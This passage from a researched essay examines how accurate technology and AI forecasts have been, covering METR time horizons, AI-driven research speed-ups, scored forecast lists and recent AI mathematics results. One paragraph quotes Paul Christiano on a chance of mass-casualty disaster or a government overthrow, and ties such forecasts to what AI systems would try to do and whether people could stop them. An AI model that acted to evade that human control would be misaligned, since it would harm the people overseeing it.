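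### When a technology speeds up its own development

Farmer and Lafond's model assumes that the drift is constant, though the forecaster is unsure of its value. AI may break this assumption, because AI researchers increasingly use AI in their work. METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic in 2026 investigating this. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they concluded that by October the company was improving its systems on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. They attributed around 80 per cent of the speed-up to the use of AI, but this estimate is also very uncertain.

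An unnoticed change of this size would ruin a forecast. If a forecast assumes that a quantity will double every seven months, but it actually doubles every three and a half, the forecast will be too low by a factor of about 11 after two years.

The evidence for the change is hard to judge. METR warned that its index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look like an acceleration. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic also redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement.

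In his 1998 comment on Vinge, however, Hanson pointed out that computers had made chip designers far more productive for decades without accelerating Moore's law, because the designers' tasks got harder at the same time. The same could happen in AI research. METR's data up to March 2025 fitted a constant rate of growth much better than a hyperbola, whose growth rate keeps rising until the curve reaches infinity at a definite date. But those data end before the speed-up that METR reports at Anthropic.

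### Chislenko's giraffe and the S-shaped curve

Alexander Chislenko, another of the 1998 commentators, objected to the choice of what to measure. He said people had first watched the world's population, which for a time seemed to follow a hyperbolic law. When its growth slowed, they turned to energy consumption, then expansion into space, then computer memory and speed. He thought people naturally pay most attention to whatever is about to peak, because its recent growth has been the most exciting. He called projection without any analysis of mechanisms "just a mental exercise", and remembered working out with his son when the boy would be as big as a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years. At that rate, a boy 1.2 metres tall would reach a giraffe's height of five metres in just over ten years.

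This is a serious objection to any famous trend. If people choose a quantity because it has recently grown unusually fast, they should expect it to grow more slowly later, even if nothing about the technology has changed. The objection applies less to Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts, because they used whatever data they could find and made a forecast from every possible year. Chislenko's own last example has held up only partly. Computer memory and total computing power kept growing for decades after 1998, but the clock speed of individual processors stopped rising much in the mid-2000s.

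Chislenko's boy will stop growing because height follows an S-shaped curve, like the logistic growth that Sandberg described. METR does not fit a logistic curve to its data because it has seen no sign of slowing, and because tiny differences early in such a curve lead to very different ceilings. Both reasons are sound, but neither shows that the ceiling is far away. When a logistic quantity reaches a tenth of its ceiling, its growth rate is only 10 per cent below the initial one, a drop that noise in the measurements could easily hide. It reaches half its ceiling, where its growth rate is half the initial one, only 3.2 initial doubling times later, or about 13 months if the initial doubling time is four months.

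The conservation of energy limits the efficiency of solar panels, but nobody knows of a comparable limit on the length of task a machine can complete. Even if one method reaches its limit, the technology may keep improving because engineers can switch to another method and start a new curve, as they did when transistors replaced vacuum tubes.

### From a capability to its consequences

Even if a trend continues, people may learn little from it about what they most want to know. METR warns that an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI can do any job that takes eight hours a day. Its tasks are mostly about software and have clear goals that a computer can check. The human times come from people who were new to the problem, unlike an employee of several years. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, adds that hardly any of the tasks penalize mistakes or require sparing use of a limited resource,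 and that none involves working with or against others. He concludes that the benchmark provides almost no information about whether AI will soon replace many workers.

Similar growth appears in some real work, though at a much lower level. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often AI agents at the company complete research tasks on their own. Between March and October 2026, the rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's curve to these two ranges gives a 50 per cent horizon of roughly 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. Two ranges are a thin basis for a curve, but the October figure is far below the 12 hours that METR had measured in February, while the implied doubling time of about five months is fairly close to METR's.

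Progress looks slower when agents are held to a higher standard of reliability. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* finds that the length of task OpenAI's agents complete 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than extensions of METR's chart would predict. AI lags further behind on work that needs judgement. METR reported in its November update that AI systems had designed new tests of AI for its researchers, who found none of them useful.

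Consequences are easier to infer from price forecasts. Nagy and colleagues forecast that electricity from home solar systems would cost about 2 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2030, with an expected range from 0.4 to 11 cents. Coal power cost about 5 cents at the time of the forecast, so someone who trusted the central figure could infer that many buyers would switch. The time horizon has no comparable benchmark. If it doubled every four months, it would grow from 12 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours in about two and a half years, but nobody could tell from that number whether a system with that horizon could run a company or only finish very long programming tasks.

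Some of the most alarming forecasts depend on more than measured trends. Mother Jones quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, who saw "a reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or somebody would overthrow the government. He may be right, but rising test scores can't establish it, because the forecast also depends on what AI systems would try to do and how well people could stop them. Nobody has twenty years of measurements to extend for either of those.

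## How accurate long-range technology forecasts have been

Farmer and Lafond tested formulas by applying them to old data. But most published forecasts are sentences in books, magazines and government reports, and somebody has to judge afterwards whether each one came true.

Arguments about such forecasts usually rely on examples, and nuclear power provides examples of both too much doubt and too much confidence. In September 1933 *The Times* reported a speech in which the physicist Ernest Rutherford said that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was "talking moonshine". Chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom five years later. In September 1954 Lewis Strauss, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, told a meeting of science writers to expect electricity "too cheap to meter" in their children's homes. Nuclear electricity has instead become more expensive.

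Examples like these can't show how often forecasts fail, because nobody knows how many other forecasts there were. Ten blunders would be a terrible record out of twenty forecasts but an excellent one out of ten thousand. People also pick examples that suit their case. Luke Muehlhauser, who reviewed forecasts of ten years or more for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, noticed that writers who thought long-range forecasting was feasible listed forecasts that looked prescient, while writers who thought it wasn't listed failures. To estimate a failure rate, someone has to score every forecast on a list.

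### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

The best-known list of this kind is in *The Year 2000* (1967), by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American research organisation. They named a hundred innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. In *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), Albright reports that eight people with scientific and industrial experience rated each item from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What were they thinking?"), with 2 for a good prediction that had come true and 3 for "not yet". About 45 of the hundred had an average rating of 2 or lower, which Albright counted as accurate.

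The judges gave some of their best ratings to cheap worldwide communication and the widespread use of computers in business, and some of their worst to human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining. Because the ratings were averaged, if seven judges rated an item 2 and one rated it 3, it would score 2.125 and count as a failure, even though seven of the eight thought it had come true.

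The futurist Andy Hines later scored the same list, expecting a better result. He found that 49 per cent of the innovations had clearly occurred by 2000, roughly the same share as Albright's judges had found. Another 25 per cent were close, and counting these would have raised the score to 74 per cent.

Kahn and Wiener gave no probabilities for the individual items on their first list, but they wrote that a responsible person could argue a "great likelihood" for each one, and that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of these estimates. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, thinks their next list counts against a looser reading, on which they meant only that most of the items were fairly likely. That list contains 25 "less likely" innovations, which they called even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. The top of that range,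 five to one in favour, is a probability of 0.83, so they must have thought the items on the first list were more likely than that.

If they had given each of the hundred a probability of 0.9 and 45 had come true, their Brier score would have been about 0.45, much worse than the 0.25 for answering 0.5 to everything. That would show they were much too sure of themselves, but it's hard to say whether getting 45 right was impressive, because nobody asked other experts about the same hundred items in 1967.

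### Scoring the date and scoring the technology

Kahn and Wiener gave one deadline for the whole list. When each forecast has its own date, a scorer can also measure how close the date was. The Tauri Group, an American consultancy, did this for the US Department of Defense. Its analysts counted a forecast as a success if the predicted year was off by no more than 30 per cent of the time between the forecast and that year. An event predicted in 1990 for 2000 would have to happen between 1997 and 2003.

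*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) reported results for about 300 forecasts. According to *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018), 38 to 39 per cent of the forecasts for up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14 per cent of the longer-range ones did. *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (New Space Economy, 2026) reports that the analysts later extended the work to 1,055 forecasts and again found that shorter-range ones did better.

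Open Philanthropy later paid the same company, by then part of Bryce Space and Technology, to study only long-range forecasts. In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, Mullins (2018) took forecasts of ten years or more from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000. The forecasts covered population, energy and the economy as well as technology. Her team's researchers looked for evidence of whether and when each event had happened, and a senior analyst checked their work. Of the 435 forecasts they could verify, 152 (35 per cent) succeeded. The success rate for technology forecasts alone was 37 per cent.

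The success rate hardly changed with the length of the forecast. It was 34 per cent at ten years, 33 per cent at 11 to 20 years and 36 per cent beyond that. But the scoring rule is more lenient on long forecasts, since it allows an error of three years on a ten-year forecast and nine years on a thirty-year forecast.

Kott and Perconti, both of the US Army Research Laboratory, got a much higher figure for military technology. They collected 81 statements about ground warfare in 2020 from five sources published between 1991 and 2000, one of them a novel. Ten senior Army scientists rated how true the statements were from 0 to 1, though not all of them rated every statement, and the average rating was 0.76. They finished rating by 2018, so a few of the missing technologies could still have arrived by 2020.

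Kott and Perconti's rule largely ignored timing. A technology counted if, by 2020, somebody anywhere had built and tested a complete system, put one on sale or used one, even experimentally. Suppose a forecaster wrote in 1996 that a weapon would exist in 2020, and it was ready in 2003. Kott and Perconti would call the forecast entirely true. It would fail under the Tauri Group's rule, which allows an error of only about seven years, because the weapon arrived 17 years early. If the weapon arrived in 2025, the results would be reversed. Because each rule can pass forecasts that the other fails, the difference between 76 and 14 per cent means little.

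Kott and Perconti also found that 81 per cent of the same statements were at least half true, and that 89 per cent pointed to research that had advanced and still attracted investment. The second measure is so generous that forecasts of commercial fusion power could have counted as correct for decades.

### Markets and famous futurists

Funk (2017), in *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*, judged forecasts by later sales. *MIT Technology Review* picked ten "breakthrough technologies" in each of 2001, 2003, 2004 and 2005, saying that they would soon have a profound effect on the economy. Funk looked up their annual sales about a decade later, mostly for 2015. He left out seven, including "untangling code", because he could find no market data and thought the terms too broad. Of the other 33, four had annual sales of more than $10 billion, and about two thirds had less than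 $1 billion.

This test is hard on technologies that may still be young. Natural language processing, one of the 2001 choices, had sales of less than $5 billion in Funk's data, but has since become the basis of ChatGPT and its rivals. Funk was also generous in places, crediting the magazine with the market for "big data" when it had written only about data mining.

Funk also looked for technologies that the magazine had missed. He found eight that took off after 2003, had sales of more than $10 billion by 2015 and never appeared on its lists. The largest were smartphones, at $400 billion, and cloud computing, at $175 billion. Because Funk chose these eight with hindsight, they don't show how often the magazine missed important technologies. But scorers rarely look for omissions, and they can't find them by checking only the forecasts that were made. Kott and Perconti acknowledge this limitation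 in their own study, and point out that an unforeseen weapon may be as harmful to an army as a false alarm.

Scores for individual futurists depend heavily on who does the scoring. The inventor Ray Kurzweil made many predictions for 2009 and 2019 in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). According to Hines, Kurzweil later claimed that 78 per cent of his predictions were exactly right, 3 per cent were wrong and the rest were close. Stuart Armstrong, who catalogued AI predictions with Sotala, asked volunteers to judge the predictions, and they rated about half of those for 2009 right and half wrong. For 2019, 34 volunteers assessed 105 statements and rated more than half of them plainly false. Other published scores for Kurzweil go as low as 7 per cent. Hines and his colleagues rated their own forecasts about 67 per cent right.

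Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, paid researchers to score the predictions of three science-fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He thought Heinlein's record was much worse than Asimov's, but titled his 2022 article *The Track Record of Futurists Seems … Fine*. Because all three writers are famous partly for their visions of the future, their records may be better than those of forgotten writers whose predictions failed.

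### Why the scores differ

The studies that scored whole lists of forecasts used four different rules, so their percentages are not on the same scale.

| Study | Forecasts scored | Years ahead | What counted as right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 | Up to 33 | Eight judges' average rating was "okay" or better | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | About 300 | Up to 20 | Event came within 30% of the predicted time | 38–39% up to ten years, 14% beyond |
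| Mullins | 435 | 10 or more | The same | 35% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 | 20–30 | A working system existed somewhere by 2020 | 76% |
| Funk | 33 | 10–14 | Sales above $10 billion | 12% |

Even when scorers agree on a rule, vague wording can make it unclear whether a forecast came true. In his review for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser quotes a 1964 forecast that a "central data storage facility with wide access" would be in use for looking up information between 1971 and 1991. He points out that the decade in which it came true depends on whether "wide access" means thousands, millions or billions of people.

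A lenient scorer could mark the forecast correct by 1973, when American lawyers could use Lexis to search court decisions stored on a central computer. If "wide access" means millions of people, the forecast still succeeds, because by the end of the 1980s millions of French homes had a Minitel, a small terminal that gave access to information services over the telephone line. A strict scorer might require access for a large part of humanity, which would make the forecast 14 years late, since the internet reached its billionth user around 2005. A scorer who also excluded the internet because it is not a central facility would conclude that the forecast has never come true.

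A few dozen vague predictions can decide a forecaster's reputation. Suppose that of a hundred predictions, 30 are clearly true, 30 are clearly false and 40 are vague, like the one about data storage. Three honest scorers could report 70 per cent accuracy by counting the vague ones as true, 30 per cent by counting them as false, or 50 per cent by leaving them out. Forecasters who score their own work can say they know what they meant, but after the event they may find the meaning that came true easiest to remember.

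Precise forecasts leave less room for interpretation, but they still leave some. A 1972 forecast put the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air at 380 parts per million by 2000. The true figure was about 370, so the forecast was only 3 per cent too high. But the concentration was already about 327 in 1972, so the forecast overestimated the rise by about a quarter. The concentration reached 380 in 2005, five years later than forecast. The Tauri Group's rule would still count the forecast as a success, because it allows a 28-year forecast to miss by more than eight years.

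Mullins treated every forecast as a forecast of a date. Muehlhauser commissioned her study, but he objects to this method because it often leads to strange verdicts, and he doesn't think anyone should draw major conclusions from the study.

Scorers also have to leave out many forecasts because they can't find out what happened. Mullins judged 761 forecasts clear enough to check but could verify only 435 of them. The success rate for all 761 could therefore be anywhere from 20 per cent, if every unverified forecast failed, to 63 per cent, if every one succeeded. Neither extreme is likely, but the unverified forecasts may well differ from the others, since official population statistics are easier to find than records of when an obscure machine first worked.

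The scorers also need a baseline, because anyone can be right most of the time by making easy forecasts. Mullins estimated that a random guess would succeed 21 per cent of the time, assuming that guesses were spread evenly over 36 years and events over 59. Muehlhauser does not find this assumption convincing. Mullins concluded that all seven forecasting methods in her data beat guessing, even though two of them scored below 21 per cent, including expert opinion at 17 per cent. She had tested only whether each method was significantly *worse* than guessing, so the test could not show that any method was better.

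When forecasters have to choose between two answers, their accuracy can be compared with chance, which is a better baseline. Kott and Perconti describe a study in which forecasters in 1981 predicted that, of 18 possible developments in mental health care, nine would happen and nine would not. Thirty years later, 13 of the 18 predictions had proved right. Someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about one time in twenty, so this is some evidence of skill. It would be weaker evidence if some of the developments had been obvious from the start.

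This evidence can't show whether the forecasters were well calibrated, because hardly any of them gave probabilities. Muehlhauser also found that forecasters seem never to have gone back to check even the most prominent long-range forecasts, which may mean they cared more about being interesting than about being right.

### How firm the patterns are

The best-supported pattern is that forecasts about computing are more accurate than forecasts about other technologies. Three sets of scorers reached similar results using forecasts from different decades. In Albright's study, about 80 per cent of the forecasts in computers and communication were correct, compared with half or less in each of the eight other fields. Kott and Perconti found average accuracy scores of 0.87 for technologies that gather or process information and 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and protection. If the two groups were equally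 predictable, a gap that large would arise by chance less than 4 per cent of the time. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others.

The reason computing forecasts have been more accurate is less certain. Albright suggests that by 1967 computing already had steady trends in cost and performance that forecasters could extend, as Moore had done two years earlier. This is plausible, but Fye and colleagues could not explain the difference from their data. The greater accuracy also doesn't mean that people foresee most developments in computing. All eight of the successful technologies that Funk says *MIT Technology Review* missed depend on computers.

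Forecasts that use numbers also tend to get dates right more often than forecasts that rely on opinion. In Mullins's data, before she removed outliers, forecasts from measured trends succeeded 48 per cent of the time and forecasts from expert opinion 16 per cent. The evidence that the method causes the difference is weaker, because nobody assigned questions to methods at random. A forecaster can extend a trend only if someone has already been measuring it, and questions about measured trends may be easier whatever the method.

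Accuracy also depended on the document. Nearly all of Mullins's expert forecasts came from a single 1964 report, whose questions may simply have been hard or badly worded. Among the three documents that used measured trends, accuracy ranged from 20 per cent for a United Nations report on agriculture to 68 per cent for a NASA report on space.

Fye and colleagues found that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen, while quantitative methods are best at predicting when. The finding about experts has not held up well. In Mullins's sample, only about a third of the events that experts predicted had happened at all by 2018, compared with about two thirds of those predicted from measured trends. This is not strong evidence against experts, because their forecasts came almost entirely from one report, but it leaves little reason to rely on the distinction Fye and colleagues drew.

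Studies disagree on how quickly forecasts lose accuracy as they reach further ahead. Fye and colleagues found a steep drop after ten years, while Mullins found no further drop between ten years and more than twenty. The psychologist Philip Tetlock has run better-designed studies, with clear questions and stated probabilities, but mainly on politics and economics. He wrote that experts' accuracy declined toward chance five years out. Muehlhauser looked at the scores and found the decline smaller than he had expected. In a later tournament, the best forecasters were roughly as accurate a year before a question closed as four months before. Neither result provides much evidence about how well people can forecast a technology thirty years away.

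Mullins and Fye and colleagues both report that, for events that have happened, forecasters were as likely to predict too late a date as too early a date. This is misleading about forecasts as a whole because it leaves out events that had not happened, which have no date to compare with the forecast. Mullins's calculation covers 236 events and excludes nearly 200 that had not happened, many of which forecasters had expected years before. If those could be included, the forecasts would look too optimistic on average.

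*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared predictions by Americans with what later happened. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Technical experts did little better than other people, and specialists had no advantage in their own fields. Predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself.

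This is only one study, of forecasts made long ago, but there is reason to expect the same result elsewhere, because predicting a technology's effects requires predicting both the technology and how people will respond to it. Someone who predicted in 1900 that cars would empty the city centres had to be right about cars and about where people would choose to live. If she gave cheap cars a probability of 0.5, and the move to the suburbs a probability of 0.6 if cars became cheap, the probability of both was 0.3. Vinge's claim that the future is unknowable was also about effects, which people have found harder to predict than the technologies themselves, even when the inventors were human.

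## How accurate predictions about AI have been

For decades, the best-known predictions about AI failed because they overestimated how fast it would progress. Since about 2021, researchers and professional forecasters have more often underestimated its progress. Forecasters therefore can't correct for past mistakes by always moving their predicted dates in the same direction.

### Machines due by 1968, 1985 and 2000

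Herbert Simon and Allen Newell helped to write one of the first AI programs, which proved theorems in logic. In November 1957 Simon presented their predictions about computers at a banquet for operations researchers. The printed address, *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it, and would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. It also predicted that a computer would write music that critics admired, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs.

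In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. In 1968 the best chess programs were still well below master level, according to AGIRecord, an online list of failed predictions. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. A program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s, in 1996, but a person had thought of the conjecture. Someone with a strict definition of "discover" and "important" might not accept any machine's theorem before 2026. The theorem prediction was therefore between 28 and 58 years late, depending on how those words are defined.

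Simon and Newell also predicted that "in a visible future" computers would handle the whole range of problems that people do (Conversable Economist, *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived*, 2020). That phrase gives no specific date, so nobody can say when the forecast should have come true.

In *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. The same year, Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built before the end of the century. Both were wrong, but Simon was more definite. If Good meant a probability of 0.6, his Brier score is 0.36, somewhat worse than the 0.25 for answering 0.5. If Simon meant 0.95, his score is 0.90.

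### The sceptics' misses

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made fun of such forecasts in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a paper for the RAND Corporation. He observed that no program could yet play even amateur chess. Two years later Mac Hack, a program from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), beat Dreyfus at chess. He objected, fairly, that he had only described the programs of 1965 and had predicted nothing about later ones.

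Hubert Dreyfus argued that chess masters see at once which few moves matter, while a program has to search through the alternatives, and he doubted that searching could make up the difference. His doubt seemed justified for about thirty years, until Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov by examining some 200 million positions a second.

Other sceptics made less accurate predictions. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence, and might rather talk about poetry than play chess. Deep Blue could only play chess. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told *The New York Times* that computers might need a hundred years or more to beat humans at the board game Go. The program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 19 years later.

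In 1968 the chess master David Levy bet several AI researchers that no program would beat him in a match within ten years, and in 1978 he won the bet. A program called Deep Thought beat him easily in 1989, so his prediction would have been wrong without the deadline.

Dreyfus's criticism is one of five famous predictions that Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh examined in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*. They concluded that experts are generally overconfident and that explicit models do better than expert judgement, but five cases chosen for their fame can't show how common either pattern is.

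### Ninety-five predicted dates

Armstrong and Sotala collected every dated prediction of human-level AI they could find, 95 in all. The most common prediction was that human-level AI would arrive 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. They reported that experts contradicted one another, and that expert predictions looked just like those of non-experts and like old predictions that had already failed.

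A predicted date that keeps receding doesn't prove that forecasters are mistaken, even if, as the last finding suggests, people have always said "about twenty years" and always will. Suppose that AI has the same 3.4 per cent chance of arriving in any year, given that it hasn't arrived yet. The chance that it doesn't arrive within twenty years is then 0.966²⁰, or about one half. A perfectly informed forecaster would say "even odds within twenty years" every year until it arrived. She would be only mildly surprised if it hadn't arrived after forty years, because the chance of that is about one in four.

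The finding about experts turned out to rest on a misread spreadsheet. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that the data did not divide people into experts and non-experts at all. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column with the label "expert authority", which recorded how somebody had reached a prediction. An expert who gave reasons could land on the non-expert side, and an amateur who deferred to experts could land on the other. Kurzweil, Good and Moravec each appeared on both sides. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made the mistake, and Armstrong counted again using four groups:

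| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers trying to build general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups now look quite different, though Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse". People who were trying to build a general AI expected it soonest. That could be because they knew more, but optimists are also more likely to choose such work. *Accuracy of AI Predictions*, by AI Impacts, a research group that Grace leads, suggests that published dates are too early on average, both because optimists choose this work and because editors and readers prefer exciting forecasts. AI Impacts still considers AI predictions "fairly informative".

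### When forecasters began to expect too little

Those 95 predictions could not be scored for small errors, because human-level AI either exists or doesn't. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, allow finer scoring. In 2021 the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt paid professional forecasters to predict the best scores on several of them. One was MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions. The best program then scored about 7 per cent on it, and the forecasters expected 12.7 per cent by June 2022 and about 50 per cent by June 2025. Steinhardt thought the second figure surprisingly high. Google's Minerva scored 50.3 per cent in June 2022, three years ahead of the forecast.

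Although the forecasters underestimated some results, they overestimated performance on a test of recognising images altered to deceive the program. The forecast was 70.4 per cent, and the best result was 66.6 per cent.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which Tetlock co-founded, ran a larger tournament in 2022. It recruited 89 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments, and 80 experts, some of them on AI. In September 2025 FRI published scores for the questions whose answers were known by then. Four were about AI: results on MATH and two other benchmarks, and whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. On average, the superforecasters had given a probability of 9.7 per cent to what happened, and the AI experts 24.6 per cent. For the gold medal, which AI systems achieved in July 2025, the superforecasters had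 given 2.3 per cent and the AI experts 8.6 per cent.

Language models improved faster than people expected, which raised all four results. If the four outcomes had been unrelated, well-calibrated forecasters who gave such low probabilities would see all four happen less than once in ten thousand tries. Because the outcomes were closely related, the scores are good evidence that the superforecasters misjudged language models, but weak evidence about how well they would forecast another technology.

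### A famous theorem in 2054

AI Impacts has surveyed much larger numbers of researchers. According to its *FAQ*, Grace led surveys in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 of people who publish on AI. One question is about a long-standing unsolved mathematical problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Since 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered a million dollars for the solution of each.

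VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* reports that researchers surveyed in 2023 expected AI to reach a 50% chance of beating humans at all tasks in 27 years, or by 2050. The next survey, in December 2024, drew over a thousand researchers, and their median answer was about 2054, according to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). After a year of rapid progress in AI, the expected date had not moved closer. It was about four years later, a difference small enough to be chance.

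In 2025, FRI began a standing panel of experts and other forecasters and asked them an easier version of the question. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium problem by 2040. Benjamin Todd, who founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours and sits on the panel, gave a 7 per cent chance that AI would solve one by December 2027.

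Then several claims came within three months. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that an internal system had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems by proving that the equations for fluid flow can break down in a finite time. In October the company released 706 further results at once, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI model, Claude, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are spread out.

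FRI's superforecasters had recently given a 10 per cent chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. The mathematician Terence Tao had speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Zvi quotes Yudkowsky, who wrote that a week before the proof was announced, forecasters still expected it in 2035.

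### How well the claims have held up

A forecast can be scored as wrong only if the event really happened, and the evidence for these proofs varies. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis has the strongest support. Alpöge released it as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Such a proof could still fail to establish the intended result if its author stated a slightly different theorem or made an unjustified assumption, or if the checking program has a bug.

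The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. Volunteers put the standard statement of the hypothesis in a separate file, and two independent tools confirmed that it was exactly what Alpöge had proved. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, then accepted the proof, so a mistake could go undetected only if all these programs shared a fault. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) adds that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, published his own check of all 175,187 parts and found that the main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms.

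The September claim is less certain. OpenAI published a Lean version along with its 166-page manuscript, and two weeks later NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that mathematicians believed the proof was technically correct. But in December the BBC reported that researchers still had less confidence in it than in the Riemann proof, according to Globes' *מי יקבל את הפרס על פתרון השערת רימן, המתמטיקאי או ה-AI?*. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University have announced a stronger result on the same equations, but nobody outside their team had checked it when Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* described it in November.

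Todd writes that by October AI "had solved" hundreds more open problems, but this was OpenAI's claim, and nobody has reported independently checking all the solutions. Some may contain errors, but the Riemann proof alone shows that the researchers' forecast of 2054 was too late.

AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis may not settle every forecast about it. The Clay Institute still listed the hypothesis as unsolved on 22 November. Its prize rules require publication, a two-year wait and general acceptance by mathematicians, so a question that depends on the prize can't resolve before late 2028. The institute's president said in December that it had not decided whether to award the prize for work done with AI, according to The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*

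Alpöge says that he guided Claude to the right setting for the problem and that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". Claude's contribution clearly meets the FRI panel's condition that AI should substantially assist, but someone who had forecast that AI would solve such a problem without human help could argue that it still hasn't.

The researchers' median forecast of 2054 still left some chance of a Riemann proof by 2026. If the chance were the same each year, even odds over thirty years would imply about 2.3 per cent a year, or about 4.5 per cent over the first two. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events that probability, about one in 22 happens. The Riemann proof is strong evidence against the survey only because so many other forecasts were wrong in the same direction.

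### Todd's scorecard

Todd reviewed forecasts of the previous 18 months, including his own. Many came from FRI's panel, which he joined in August 2025. His results below include FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming problems.

| Quantity | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
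| Best LiveCodeBench Pro score | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% reliability | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Yearly rate of revenue, OpenAI and Anthropic together | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

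Todd had expected faster progress than most of the panel but still greatly underestimated progress on the two benchmarks. Three of his five formal forecasts fell within the ranges he gave, and the other two were too low. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, and that experts also underestimated it, but by less.

Five forecasts are a small sample. Even if each of Todd's ranges had an 80 per cent chance of containing the answer, at least two of the five would miss about a quarter of the time. Todd also scored these end-of-year forecasts early, in October 2026. Because the best score on a benchmark can only rise, a forecast could already have proved too low by then, but it could not be shown to be too high until 31 December. Todd acknowledges that his own guess of $225 billion in revenue for leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may turn out to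 be too high.

This can't explain the FrontierMath score, which passed his forecast for the end of 2026 a year early and nearly reached his forecast for 2030.

### Company leaders, *AI 2027* and the economy

Some people expected too much of AI, most often those who run AI companies. The anonymous website AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had graded five well-known predictions by September 2026 and marked four as failures. Elon Musk had said that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had expected AI to be writing 90 per cent of code in 2025, and Sam Altman of OpenAI had expected AI agents to join the workforce that year. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who then worked part-time at Google, had said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists. The fifth prediction, that AI would win an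 Olympiad gold medal, was marked as a success.

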